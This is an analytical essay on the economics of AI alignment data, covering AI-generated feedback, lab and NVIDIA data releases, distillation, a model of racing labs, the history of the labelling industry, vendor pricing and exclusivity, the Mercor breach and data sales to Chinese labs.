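AI feedback makes each additional record much cheaper. Three million tokens is roughly 2.25 million words. A person who wrote 500 words an hour would need 4,500 hours, which would cost $225,000 at $50 an hour. If a model charged $15 per million tokens, the same amount of text would cost $45. Even if the lab generated 20 tokens for each one it kept, the bill would be $900. (The wage, writing speed and model price are assumptions for the illustration.)

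That bill leaves out most of the work. Kutasov and colleagues had to find out which conversations helped, and they describe trying many versions of a dataset as one of the most important parts of the project. For each version, they had to train a model and test it. AI feedback therefore moves much of the cost from labelling to research, and makes knowing how to build a dataset more valuable relative to the dataset itself.

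Making this data also requires a model whose judgement is good enough to label it. Kutasov's team used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice data because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they were trying to remove. Filtering transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic then used in training gave worse results than filtering them with a language model prompted to check for bad behaviour. A lab whose model already behaves well can make good data cheaply, but relying on a poor judge may produce a lot of bad data.

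The public goods problem remains even if data becomes cheap. Suppose the cost of a data point falls by 99% in the earlier model of labs that share their data. With β = 0.5, the labs would voluntarily buy about 21.5 times as much data, and both their spending and their accident losses would fall by about 78%. But the efficient amount would rise by the same factor, so with five labs it would still be 2.9 times the voluntary amount. That ratio may matter less than the fall in losses.

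AI feedback also lets smaller producers make alignment data. Gretel (2024), a synthetic data company, used openly licensed models to make 8,361 safety records, each with a prompt, a response and a safer response. It published them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Records like these can help a developer get started, but they don't contain the frontier labs' knowledge of how their newest models fail.

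### What labs and chip makers release

In 2022, Anthropic published the best-known early release, about 170,000 human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, under the permissive MIT licence. Outside researchers could use the dataset to train reward models. It is now mainly of historical value because the answers came from models that are far out of date.

OpenAI's recent releases mostly concern what people want from a model. In August 2025 it shared a dataset of public views on how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) then released prompts on contested subjects with criteria for judging the answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers and rated criteria from −10 to 10, and they could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. For a question about universal basic income, one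 criterion is that the answer should include evidence from real trials.

The full version of CoVal keeps criteria that conflict, while the shorter version selects up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. In a follow-up study, scores based on either version predicted which answer a person preferred a little over 60% of the time. The dataset is useful for studying disagreement but a weak guide to what any one person wants. OpenAI says the criteria represent the participants' views, not its own.

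Meta has released a much larger set of human judgments. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied how preferences differ among 15,000 people in five countries. The accompanying Community Alignment dataset is openly available and contains 233,319 comparisons in several languages, including multi-turn conversations. It could help a developer avoid treating one group's preferences as everyone's.

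NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most labs train on, releases far more data, but little of it concerns values or safety. Its Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset has about 30 million samples, and NVIDIA classes almost 20 million of them as mathematics. ThakiCloud describes another NVIDIA release, from July 2025, with 25.7 million samples, all synthetic, covering mathematics, coding, science, general reasoning and tool use. That release has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which permits commercial use with attribution. NVIDIA also publishes RL environments and datasets in a collection called NeMo Gym, according to its documentation for one of the Nemotron 3 models.

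The company's open data totals more than 2 petabytes across more than 180 datasets, by daily.dev's count. That total includes robot movements, protein structures and text for training base models, so the size of an open data programme is a poor measure of how much alignment data it supplies.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released post-training data with its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, including preference pairs generated with other models. Google published the weights of its Gemma 3 models that year, which lets anyone run them and train them further, but it did not release the post-training data it used to shape their behavior.

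Anthropic's most open release of alignment material is Claude's constitution, whose CC0 licence permits any use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI uses the same licence for its own behaviour guidelines, which form part of GPT-5's training data. Both labs release their principles more freely than the examples they make from them. Their reports on the ethical advice and beneficial traits data describe methods and results but do not release the data.

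### Why give data away?

NVIDIA has the clearest commercial reason to release data. Chips and training data are complements, because a developer who can download good data is more likely to train a model and need computing power. ByteByteGo calls NVIDIA the world's largest publisher of open AI models and notes that these models run on the chips NVIDIA sells.

ClimbMix, one of NVIDIA's own examples, complicates this explanation. NVIDIA reports that this dataset for training base models cut the chip time needed for a popular training exercise by about a third. That reduces chip sales per model, though the company could still gain if lower costs led more people to train models. The ClimbMix licence also forbids commercial use, so openly available data is not always free for a competing business to use.

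OpenAI and Anthropic are more likely to publish because they want help from outsiders. Hitzig and colleagues released the unprocessed CoVal criteria partly to encourage others to find better ways of combining them. Anthropic says publishing the constitution lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour and give useful feedback. Customers who report mismatches give Anthropic some free testing. Publishing also improves a lab's reputation if the public can see that its model follows the stated principles.

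A lab may also release alignment data to set standards. If other developers adopt its principles or data format, they may build tools that suit its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow free copying of their guidelines, but each still writes its own, so neither document has become a common standard. Releasing data may also help a lab recruit, because researchers often want credit for their work. But a lab can give them credit by publishing a paper without the dataset, and the lab reports do name their authors.

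Labs have the strongest reasons to withhold data when a competitor could train on it directly. Another lab could easily copy the 3 million tokens of ethical advice and test them on its own model within days. Releasing CoVal would help competitors less, because it mostly records disagreements that each company will resolve in its own way. Labs also have to consider users' privacy and whether the data would help an attacker.

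This explains most of the releases fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic publish material that helps outsiders understand or criticise their models, and keep more of the data that directly improves those models private. NVIDIA publishes training data because its main business isn't models. Meta is harder to explain, because it competes in models but still released a large preference dataset. Perhaps it expects to gain more from outside research than it loses to competitors.

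These motives don't guarantee a steady supply. A company that publishes data to sell chips or improve its reputation will stop when that no longer seems worthwhile. Preference data goes out of date, so existing copies would not replace new releases for long.

### Copying through a model's answers

A lab can keep its dataset private and still give competitors some of the data's value. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can do this without having the original examples or knowing what they were.

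NVIDIA used this method for part of the Llama-Nemotron dataset. It used R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, to generate 32 to 40 responses to each programming question. It kept the responses that included complete reasoning and a solution, then checked that the code was syntactically valid. DeepSeek had published R1's weights under a licence that permits this use. A company that sells access to a closed model can forbid distillation in its terms, but it can enforce them only if it notices when a customer breaks them.

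Distillation is technically close to the AI feedback that labs use in-house, because in both cases a developer trains on a model's output. When a competitor owns that model, the developer may be copying the results of the competitor's spending on alignment rather than reusing its own work.

This weakens the incentive to pay for data. Suppose better alignment earns a lab an extra $4 million a month until competitors catch up. If that takes a year, the lab can spend up to $48 million on the data and still break even. If distillation lets them catch up in three months, it can spend at most $12 million. Encrypting the dataset would make no difference, because competitors learn from answers that the lab has to provide to sell its product.

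The public might still benefit from the copying, since a second model could learn to behave more carefully at little cost. But the developer making the copy chooses which questions to ask, and if it asks only about programming, its model may learn little about when to refuse a request or admit uncertainty. The developer can also remove refusals before training. Distillation is therefore more likely to spread the alignment that customers want than the precautions that mainly protect people other than the customers.

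The copy will also be incomplete, because a model's answers don't reveal which red-team prompts its developer tried or which questions the developer keeps for testing. The copier could reproduce the model's usual behaviour and still know less than the developer about when it fails.

### Capability findings and safety findings

Whether publication reduces danger also depends on what a lab publishes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing labs that choose how much computing power to put into capability research. The first lab to arrive is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the risk it adds.

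The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's main illustration, three competing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 6%. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including the 75% risk, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting outcomes.

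Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) before a lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025. For a racing lab it is about 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. The rest arises because each lab wants to earn money sooner and doesn't count the whole risk.

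If every lab published its capability findings immediately, this pressure would disappear. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer improve its chance of winning. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to consider the full risk it created. In the model, labs then slow to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone imposing it.

Publication would have less effect in practice than in the model, because a delay in publishing gives the lab a head start and labs could keep some research private. Foreign competitors could also use the findings, a possibility the model leaves out.

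Gan notes that publishing safety findings would have different effects, but does not model them. In Gan's closest calculation, safety research becomes more productive at every lab. A 25% improvement would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original pace. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, which raises the chance to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

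If sharing safety findings made every lab's safety research more productive in this way, it would still be worth doing, but it would not remove the reason to race, since each lab could still get ahead on capability. The calculation also assumes that the share of computing power labs devote to safety research stays constant, so it cannot show whether a lab would do less of that research if it had to share its results or expected to get other labs' results for free.

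## How did data labelling become an industry, and what did buyers pay for?

The labelling industry grew out of Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers to do them. Amazon announced the site in November 2005, according to KubeDojo's *Data Becomes Infrastructure*, and computer scientists were soon using it to label photographs. In a 2008 example from Georgia Tech course slides, a worker earns one cent for answering whether a picture shows a dog, and labelling 100,000 images costs $5,000.

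### ImageNet

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wanted a far larger collection, with photographs of tens of thousands of kinds of things. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, estimated that one person checking two images a second would need 19 years to do the work. There were 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, and about three people had to check every image. Li had applied for federal grants and won none. In the summer of 2008 the team discovered Mechanical Turk, and by April 2010 the collection, called ImageNet, had 11 million labelled images.

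The work was cheap partly because the team designed it so that no single worker had to be reliable. Only 26% of the candidate images for mammals showed the right animal. Some workers didn't read the definitions, so the team added a quiz. Several people also voted on each image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the number of votes depended on the category, so an image of a Burmese cat might need five votes and an image of an ordinary cat far fewer.

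A later project, *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), had ImageNet labelled again at $1.50 per batch of 480 candidate images, or about 0.3 cents an image. Amazon's 20% fee came to $4,060.80, which implies a total of about $24,400 for 6.5 million judgments, an amount a university department can afford.

Li's team gave ImageNet away to researchers. In 2012 a neural network won the annual ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points, and companies that had paid nothing for the labels began investing heavily in neural networks. Companies also released their own data. Microsoft paid the crowd workers for *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a public dataset with more than 2.5 million labelled objects. Eight people looked for objects in each image, and together they missed fewer objects than any single expert did.

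Publication also let outsiders find mistakes, which they can't do when a company keeps its data private. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, were wrong. The team used software to flag suspicious labels, then spent $1,623 on Mechanical Turk workers to check them.

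### Search engines, moderators and cars

Li's slides list a start-up called Dolores Labs as a partner on Mechanical Turk. Dolores Labs became CrowdFlower, which handled recruiting, quizzes and voting for companies that didn't want to run crowd work themselves. Appen, an Australian firm that started with speech and language data in 1996, bought CrowdFlower in 2019. Sama, which began as a non-profit in 2008, hired workers in East Africa and elsewhere.

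The customers were mostly technology companies that needed people to rate search results, sort products or moderate posts. In 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, Chirag Mahapatra of the data vendor Mercor recalls typical tasks of the period, such as classifying spam and marking stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. Scale AI, which started in 2016, built much of its early business on labelling such pictures.

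Labels for cars cost more because the work takes longer. *Neglected Free Lunch* gives about 1.1 seconds to say what an ImageNet picture shows and 80 seconds to trace the outline of an object. At $7.20 an hour, the wage in the study of label errors, the first costs about 0.2 cents and the second 16 cents. A street scene with 30 objects would therefore cost about $4.80 in wages, before any checking or profit for the vendor. (The number of objects is an assumption.)

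Customers generally kept these labels to themselves, so Jones and Tonetti could cite self-driving cars as an example of duplicated data. But there were exceptions, such as when the car software company nuTonomy released nuScenes for non-commercial use in 2019, a set of street scenes that Scale had labelled. Releasing a sample attracted researchers to the company's problems without giving competitors everything it had collected.

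Vendors in this period depended on a few large customers. In January 2024, Appen told investors that Google was ending a contract that had brought in $82.8 million in 2023, about 30% of Appen's revenue.

### Judging a chatbot's answers

Around 2020, labs began to need labels that depend on the judge, such as which of two replies is more helpful, rather than labels with a right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a stop sign. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelance site Upwork to write and compare answers for InstructGPT. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above $10, which is hundreds or thousands of times the price of an ImageNet judgment.

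Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020 after struggling to get good labels at Google, Facebook and Twitter. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, OpenAI was a Surge customer by 2021 and Anthropic by 2022. To show what poor labels look like, Surge rechecked GoEmotions, a public Google dataset of Reddit comments that workers in India had sorted by emotion. It judged 30% of the labels badly wrong. One worker had labelled a sarcastic comment about cold McDonald's as love. Surge had an interest in finding errors, but anyone could check its judgments against the comments.

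Contrary Research reports that Surge charges from 50% more than its competitors to ten times as much, yet Meta spent $150 million with it in 2024 and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. The cheapest label can be poor value for a lab, because a wrong comparison wastes the computing power spent training on it and may teach the model something the lab then has to correct.

Developers published their comparisons less often as the price rose. Anthropic released its early comparisons in 2022. The following year, Meta collected more than a million for its Llama 2 model and did not release them, though it let anyone download the model. At Lambert's prices, those comparisons would have cost at least $1 million and perhaps more than $10 million.

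### Experts and simulated offices

As chatbots improved, labs needed people who could tell a correct program or contract from one that only looked correct. Companies that already knew how to find such people had an advantage. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then a small recruiting start-up, for 1,200 software engineers, according to Briefly's *Who's making the most money in AI*. Turing had matched software engineers with employers, and Handshake ran a careers network for students. Snorkel AI, a Stanford spin-off known for software that labels data automatically, began selling expert-made data in 2025.

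Labs now also buy RL environments. 硅星人Pro describes one in which a boss asks for help arranging a trip to Shanghai next week to meet someone, without saying whom. The model has to work out who it is from old messages, check the calendar and book the trip. The vendor has to build the company's email, calendar and booking system, fill them with plausible records and reset everything after each attempt. Some vendors buy the internal files of bankrupt companies for this purpose. Experts then write the rubric, which for some tasks has more than a hundred items.

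All this makes a single item expensive. The same report gives Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of how a user behaved, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a full recording of a work task. The $24,400 that bought 6.5 million ImageNet judgments would buy roughly 2,400 to 24,000 preference comparisons at Lambert's prices, or about 16 recorded tasks. One such task may teach a model far more than one label, but few university departments could buy recorded tasks in useful numbers.

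Some of these datasets go to one lab and others to several, but few become public. Vendors do publish tests, partly because a respected test advertises their experts. Surge maintains eight, covering skills such as reading charts, writing and research mathematics.

### How large the vendors are

The main vendors are private companies, so most figures come from leaks, interviews or estimates. *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) gives the usual figure for Surge. PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise* cites a Reuters report that put Surge's revenue above $1 billion and gave a figure for Scale. Reporters at The Information, a technology news site, saw Mercor's financial documents. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, has a newer estimate for Mercor.

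The annual rates in the table are a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this figure can be far higher than its revenue over the past year.

| Vendor | Reported revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Nguyen |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | PYMNTS |
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion annual rate (estimate) | End of October 2026 | Sacra |
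| Handshake's AI business | $1 billion annual rate | 2026 | Contrary Research |
| micro1 | $500 million annual rate | August 2026 | Contrary Research |

*Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion but cites no source. Mercor's growth is better documented. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reported that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, and that it raised money in November at a $20 billion valuation.

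About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year, or $559 million, came from companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Its largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such customers can leave quickly because most also buy from other vendors. Scale lost several after Meta bought a large stake in it, and Mercor lost Meta after a data breach.

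Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

Those margins suggest that Mercor operates more like a staffing agency, which has to pay people again for each order, than like a company that sells the same file repeatedly and keeps most of the price. Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 56% by 2030. Selling more existing data could help, but so could better software or a stronger bargaining position with contractors.

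### Pay, quality and harm

Pay varies widely between workers. Surge recruits through its subsidiary Data Annotation, which in August 2026 advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists such as doctors and lawyers. Contrary Research says most competitors use workers in poorer countries who earn about $5 an hour, though this can't be true of the newer firms that recruit experts. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per contractor.

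Better pay attracts people who can do harder tasks, but vendors still check their work closely. Surge uses hidden quizzes and manual review, much as Li's team did. It treats its workers as contractors, so it can cut their hours whenever orders fall and doesn't pay for benefits such as paid leave. In May 2025 it faced a lawsuit claiming that the workers were employees. If workers won such a case, the price of human data would probably rise.

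The best-documented purchase of safety data from a vendor took place in Kenya. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had signed contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a classifier to detect such material and help keep it out of ChatGPT. It agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 of that. Sama said the $12.50 also covered other costs.

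Several workers told *Time* that reading the passages had harmed their mental health, and the price of the data didn't cover that harm. The price also didn't secure a lasting supply, since Sama ended the work in February 2022, months earlier than planned. A buyer that needs people to read disturbing material for years would have to pay for counselling, shorter shifts and higher wages, or rely more on models to do the reading.

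### What buyers paid for

At each stage, companies spent most on data that improved something they sold. Search companies paid for relevance ratings, carmakers for outlined pedestrians and labs for chatbot answers that people liked. The move to expert data follows the same pattern. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic work through professions roughly in order of economic value. To build GDPval, its test of professional work, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "labs want models that do economically valuable work".

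The way labs judge vendors strengthens this tendency. Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on each purchase by training with and without the data, and they stop buying from vendors whose data turns out to be poor. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for bad data, but it favours data that raises a score the lab already tracks. A dataset meant to prevent a rare disaster may not change any such score.

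Mercor now builds tests for individual businesses, based on their own systems and policies. It expects that by 2028 it will earn more from startups and large companies outside the labs than from foundation model developers. A bank that buys such a test will learn whether an agent follows the bank's rules. As with the travel agency's chatbot, most of the benefit goes to the buyer and its customers.

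The published revenue figures for Surge, Scale and Mercor don't separate safety work from other work. Surge sells red-teaming alongside preference data, rubrics and RL environments, and one contract may cover several of these. Buyers may have a breakdown they don't publish. For Llama 2, Meta had its judges compare answers separately for helpfulness and safety, so it could presumably have worked out how much it spent on each.

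Spending on safety data may have grown a great deal even if its share of the market has fallen. If safety work made up 1% of what foundation model developers paid Mercor in the first half of 2026, it would have come to $5.6 million, or 28 times the value of OpenAI's contracts with Sama.

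## Can vendors solve the problem by selling the same data to several labs?

The best argument for leaving alignment data to the market is that vendors can sell the same data to several labs. Five labs could share the cost of the $30 million dataset, for example. The data then becomes a club good, and labs no longer pay separately for the same work.

Selling the same website copies to several labs could reduce what each lab pays. AI agents practise on these copies to learn how to use shopping and delivery sites. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a simple copy at about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them and can reuse them for later models. If four labs each ordered copies of the same 300 sites, they would spend $24 million in total. A vendor that sold one $6 million set to all four could charge each lab $1.5 million and still receive $6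 million.

### Deals on the public record

Owners of existing content already sell the same data to several labs. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 AI data deals from 2020 to 2025, which they found in company filings, announcements and press reports. They mark 18 as non-exclusive and three as exclusive. Shutterstock, for example, licensed its pictures and video to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple for $25 million to $30 million per deal. Two of the three exclusive deals are corporate takeovers or investments, and the third is News Corp's licence to OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years.

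The list is only a rough guide to alignment data. Most of the deals concern news, books, music and video that existed before any lab wanted them, and none is for safety data. The closest entry is Mercor. The list marks its whole business as non-exclusive in a single row, but a vendor can work for several labs without selling the same file to more than one of them. Both authors work for Open Data Labs, so they may have an interest in seeing data markets grow.

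An archive owner has already paid for its content, so its licence fees are almost all profit. Alignment data more often begins with an order from one lab, which can ask for exclusive rights before the work starts.

### The exclusivity premium

The best published price data is for RL environments. Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

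Suppose a vendor has 1,000 tasks that it could license to any number of labs for $400 per task, or sell exclusively to one lab for 4.5 times as much. The exclusive sale would bring in $1.8 million. Licensing to four labs would bring in $1.6 million and to five $2 million, so the vendor needs at least five customers to earn more from licensing. When copying costs nothing, licensing is more profitable only if the number of buyers is larger than the ratio of the exclusive price to the non-exclusive price.

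Copying isn't quite free, because labs use different training software and the vendor may have to adapt its tasks to each. If p is the non-exclusive price of a task, a the cost of adapting it for one lab and e the premium, the vendor prefers to serve N labs when

N(p − a) > ep − a

With p at $400, a at $50 and e at 4.5, selling to five customers earns the vendor only as much as the exclusive sale, so it needs a sixth to do better. The exclusive buyer is ready to pay now, but the sixth customer may never sign.

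Few environment companies have that many customers. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Most of the companies they name sold their environments under exclusive contracts, as the arithmetic would suggest. Exclusive contracts waste some of the data's value, because other labs that could use the data don't get it. If the 1,000 tasks cost $1 million to make, three labs could have covered the cost between them, but the vendor earns $600,000 more by selling to only one.

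A vendor that expects four or five labs to buy a licence will not grant exclusivity for less than it would earn from all of them. The premium may therefore depend more on the number of serious customers than on how much each would pay to hold the others back, so we should be careful about treating it as a measure of rivalry between labs.

The price of a licence may also matter less than it seems. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. Removing a $400 fee would lower the total cost of using the task by only a seventh. Samuelson objected to lighthouse tolls because they deter ships that cost nothing to serve, but that objection is weaker here. A lab is more likely to reject a task because it is badly made than because of the fee.

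### Would labs pay to deny each other safety data?

No published price separates safety data from other kinds, so we have to infer the answer from the labs' incentives. Suppose a lab would pay $400 for an office-work task that other labs can also use, and would lose $350 in profit for each of four competitors that trained on it. The lab would then pay up to $1,800 for exclusive use. Now suppose the data instead stops a model from helping to make a weapon. Competitors that train on it win no customers from the first lab, so that lab would pay nothing extra for exclusivity, and the vendor earns more by selling to several labs as soon as a second one wants a licence.

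The first lab might even prefer its competitors to have the data. In Gan's model of racing labs, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all, and a less severe accident could bring stricter rules for everyone.

Labs do sometimes want exclusive alignment data. Customers notice when a chatbot refuses harmless requests, so data that makes refusals more accurate gives its owner an advantage. A lab may also want sole use of a test because wide circulation would spoil it, or because it may not want competitors to know which failures it is working on.

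The conclusion that labs would pay little to keep safety data from each other is an inference, but such behavior would be normal in industries where firms compete on features and cooperate on safety standards. A lab might also pay far less than $400 for a shared task that guards against a rare danger.

### Buying data unseen

Arrow described a problem unique to selling information. A buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. A lab can't tell whether 10,000 red-team prompts are any good without reading them, and once it has read them, it could train on them. Contracts help, but a vendor that can't prove misuse will show only a sample.

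Buyers who can't judge quality may drive out the good sellers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite the economist George Akerlof, whose 1970 paper explained this with used cars, where the bad ones are called "lemons". Suppose half of all datasets are worth $1 million to a lab and cost $700,000 to make, while the other half are worth $100,000 and cost $50,000. A lab that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $550,000. Vendors of the better datasets can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. The lab then expects only bad data and offers at most $100,000.

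Something like this has happened in China. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) follows an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The lab paid 50 yuan (about $7) for each, but the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan after several layers of subcontractors took their share. Labs usually check only 3% to 5% of a delivery. The contractors polished the first 5% and used scripts to pad out the rest.

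Checking every record would catch the padding but would not show whether the data is useful, which often becomes clear only after training. Huxiu reports that one lab may judge a batch good and another judge it bad. Faults can go unnoticed even in public data. According to 硅星人Pro, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

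Labs drop vendors whose data turns out to be poor, so a vendor that expects repeat orders has reason to be honest. A newcomer, however, has no track record. Huxiu's sources say many orders depend on personal connections instead. Some labs avoid the problem by making the data themselves. The blogger bayesiansapien (2026), summarising an article by Lambert, reports that Chinese labs found much of the data on sale poor and that their researchers spend a lot of time building environments.

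A vendor can also train a model on its own data and publish the results without releasing the data. Mercor did this by training Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from about 16% to 27%. A buyer can learn a good deal from such a demonstration, though its own model may respond differently to the data.

The method works less well for rare dangers. If a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 480 attempts has about a 95% chance of finding no failures, even before training. A vendor whose data halved that rate could not show the improvement with such a test. The vendor could choose harder prompts to make failures more common, but the lab would then have to trust that those prompts resemble real attacks.

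### A handful of buyers

Once a vendor has made a dataset, it can't get its money back by refusing to sell, and the labs know this. Suppose a dataset cost $1 million to make and three labs value it at $600,000 each. If each lab bargains the price down to $300,000, the vendor collects $900,000 and loses $100,000. A vendor that foresees this will wait for a signed order before starting work, and the lab that signs first is in a strong position to demand exclusivity.

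Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies, gives them exclusive contracts and sometimes advises them on how to build the environments. They think Anthropic wants many interchangeable suppliers so that prices fall. Investors in those suppliers help pay for the cheap data, but other labs can't use it.

Labs can also stop buying. OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic but is building its own team to reduce its reliance on vendors. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently moved substantially more environment building in-house. This lets a lab avoid paying the vendor's margin and keep its training priorities confidential.

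Mercor has some bargaining power because it can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire for it. Some observers think the vendors have the upper hand, and the full headline of *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) describes Mercor as an outsourcing company that could get OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat. But Mercor depends on labs for nearly all its revenue, and its low gross margin suggests that it can't dictate terms to them.

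### When a competitor owns the vendor

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because Meta might learn its secrets. Several other labs also stopped giving Scale most of their work because, according to Kourabi and Patel, they didn't want Meta to see which data they were asking for.

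To order useful data, a lab has to tell the vendor what its model does badly. A vendor with five customers therefore knows the weaknesses of five models, and a competitor that owns half of the vendor might find them out. The reports describe a fear of leakage, and that fear was enough to make customers leave. A licence that keeps non-payers from accessing the data doesn't address it.

Labs therefore pay vendors partly for neutrality, as Buteau argues. So a vendor that planned to recover the cost of a dataset from five labs could lose most of them if its ownership changed, even if the data was good and nobody had copied it.

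### The Mercor breach

The attack on Mercor in March 2026 began with other companies' software. According to ajing (2026), hackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, on 19 March. They used credentials stolen in that attack to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects software to AI models. Those versions were online for about 40 minutes on 24 March, long enough to reach Mercor.

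On 30 March a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the alleged price was $1 million for non-exclusive use. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so at that price the files would have cost a buyer less than one day of contractor pay.

Kannegieter notes that outsiders don't know how much of the stolen material was training data and how much was source code or contractors' personal details. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, therefore went further than the evidence when he said the leak had made training data from every major lab available to China.

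Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because the breach might have revealed how labs develop their models. But *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July Mercor was seeking a $20 billion valuation. It later obtained that valuation, so investors evidently did not think leaks had ruined the business of selling data.

The breach shows that a vendor's ability to keep non-payers from using its data depends on the security of all the software it uses. When labs share a vendor, one break-in can also expose work for several of them. Kannegieter worries that companies will stop investing in specialised datasets if thieves let others use them for free, and wants the US government to help protect vendors. Theft should cause a smaller financial loss when five labs already share a dataset, because none of them was paying to be the only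 user.

### Selling to Chinese labs

Vendors can more easily find enough customers if they sell abroad. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. The figure is uncertain because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the business, who said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Huxiu puts China's budget for advanced core data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million, although that may cover a narrower range of work.

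Reports about individual vendors give some support to the idea of a substantial trade with Chinese labs. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these contributed greatly to the labs' Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 models. In November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine US vendors to work for Chinese labs, with evidence of varying strength. It said that data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba.

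Forbes also described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. The case for the market relies on this business. Later buyers avoid the cost of producing the data, and having it ready-made can also reduce the time they spend testing different approaches to training.

Critics in Washington see the same sales as a gap in American technology policy. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, complains that policymakers restrict chip exports but ignore data, and argues that existing law would let them stop the sales. Christensen (2026), in *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China*, covers a report that calls the sales a risk to national security and to America's technological lead.

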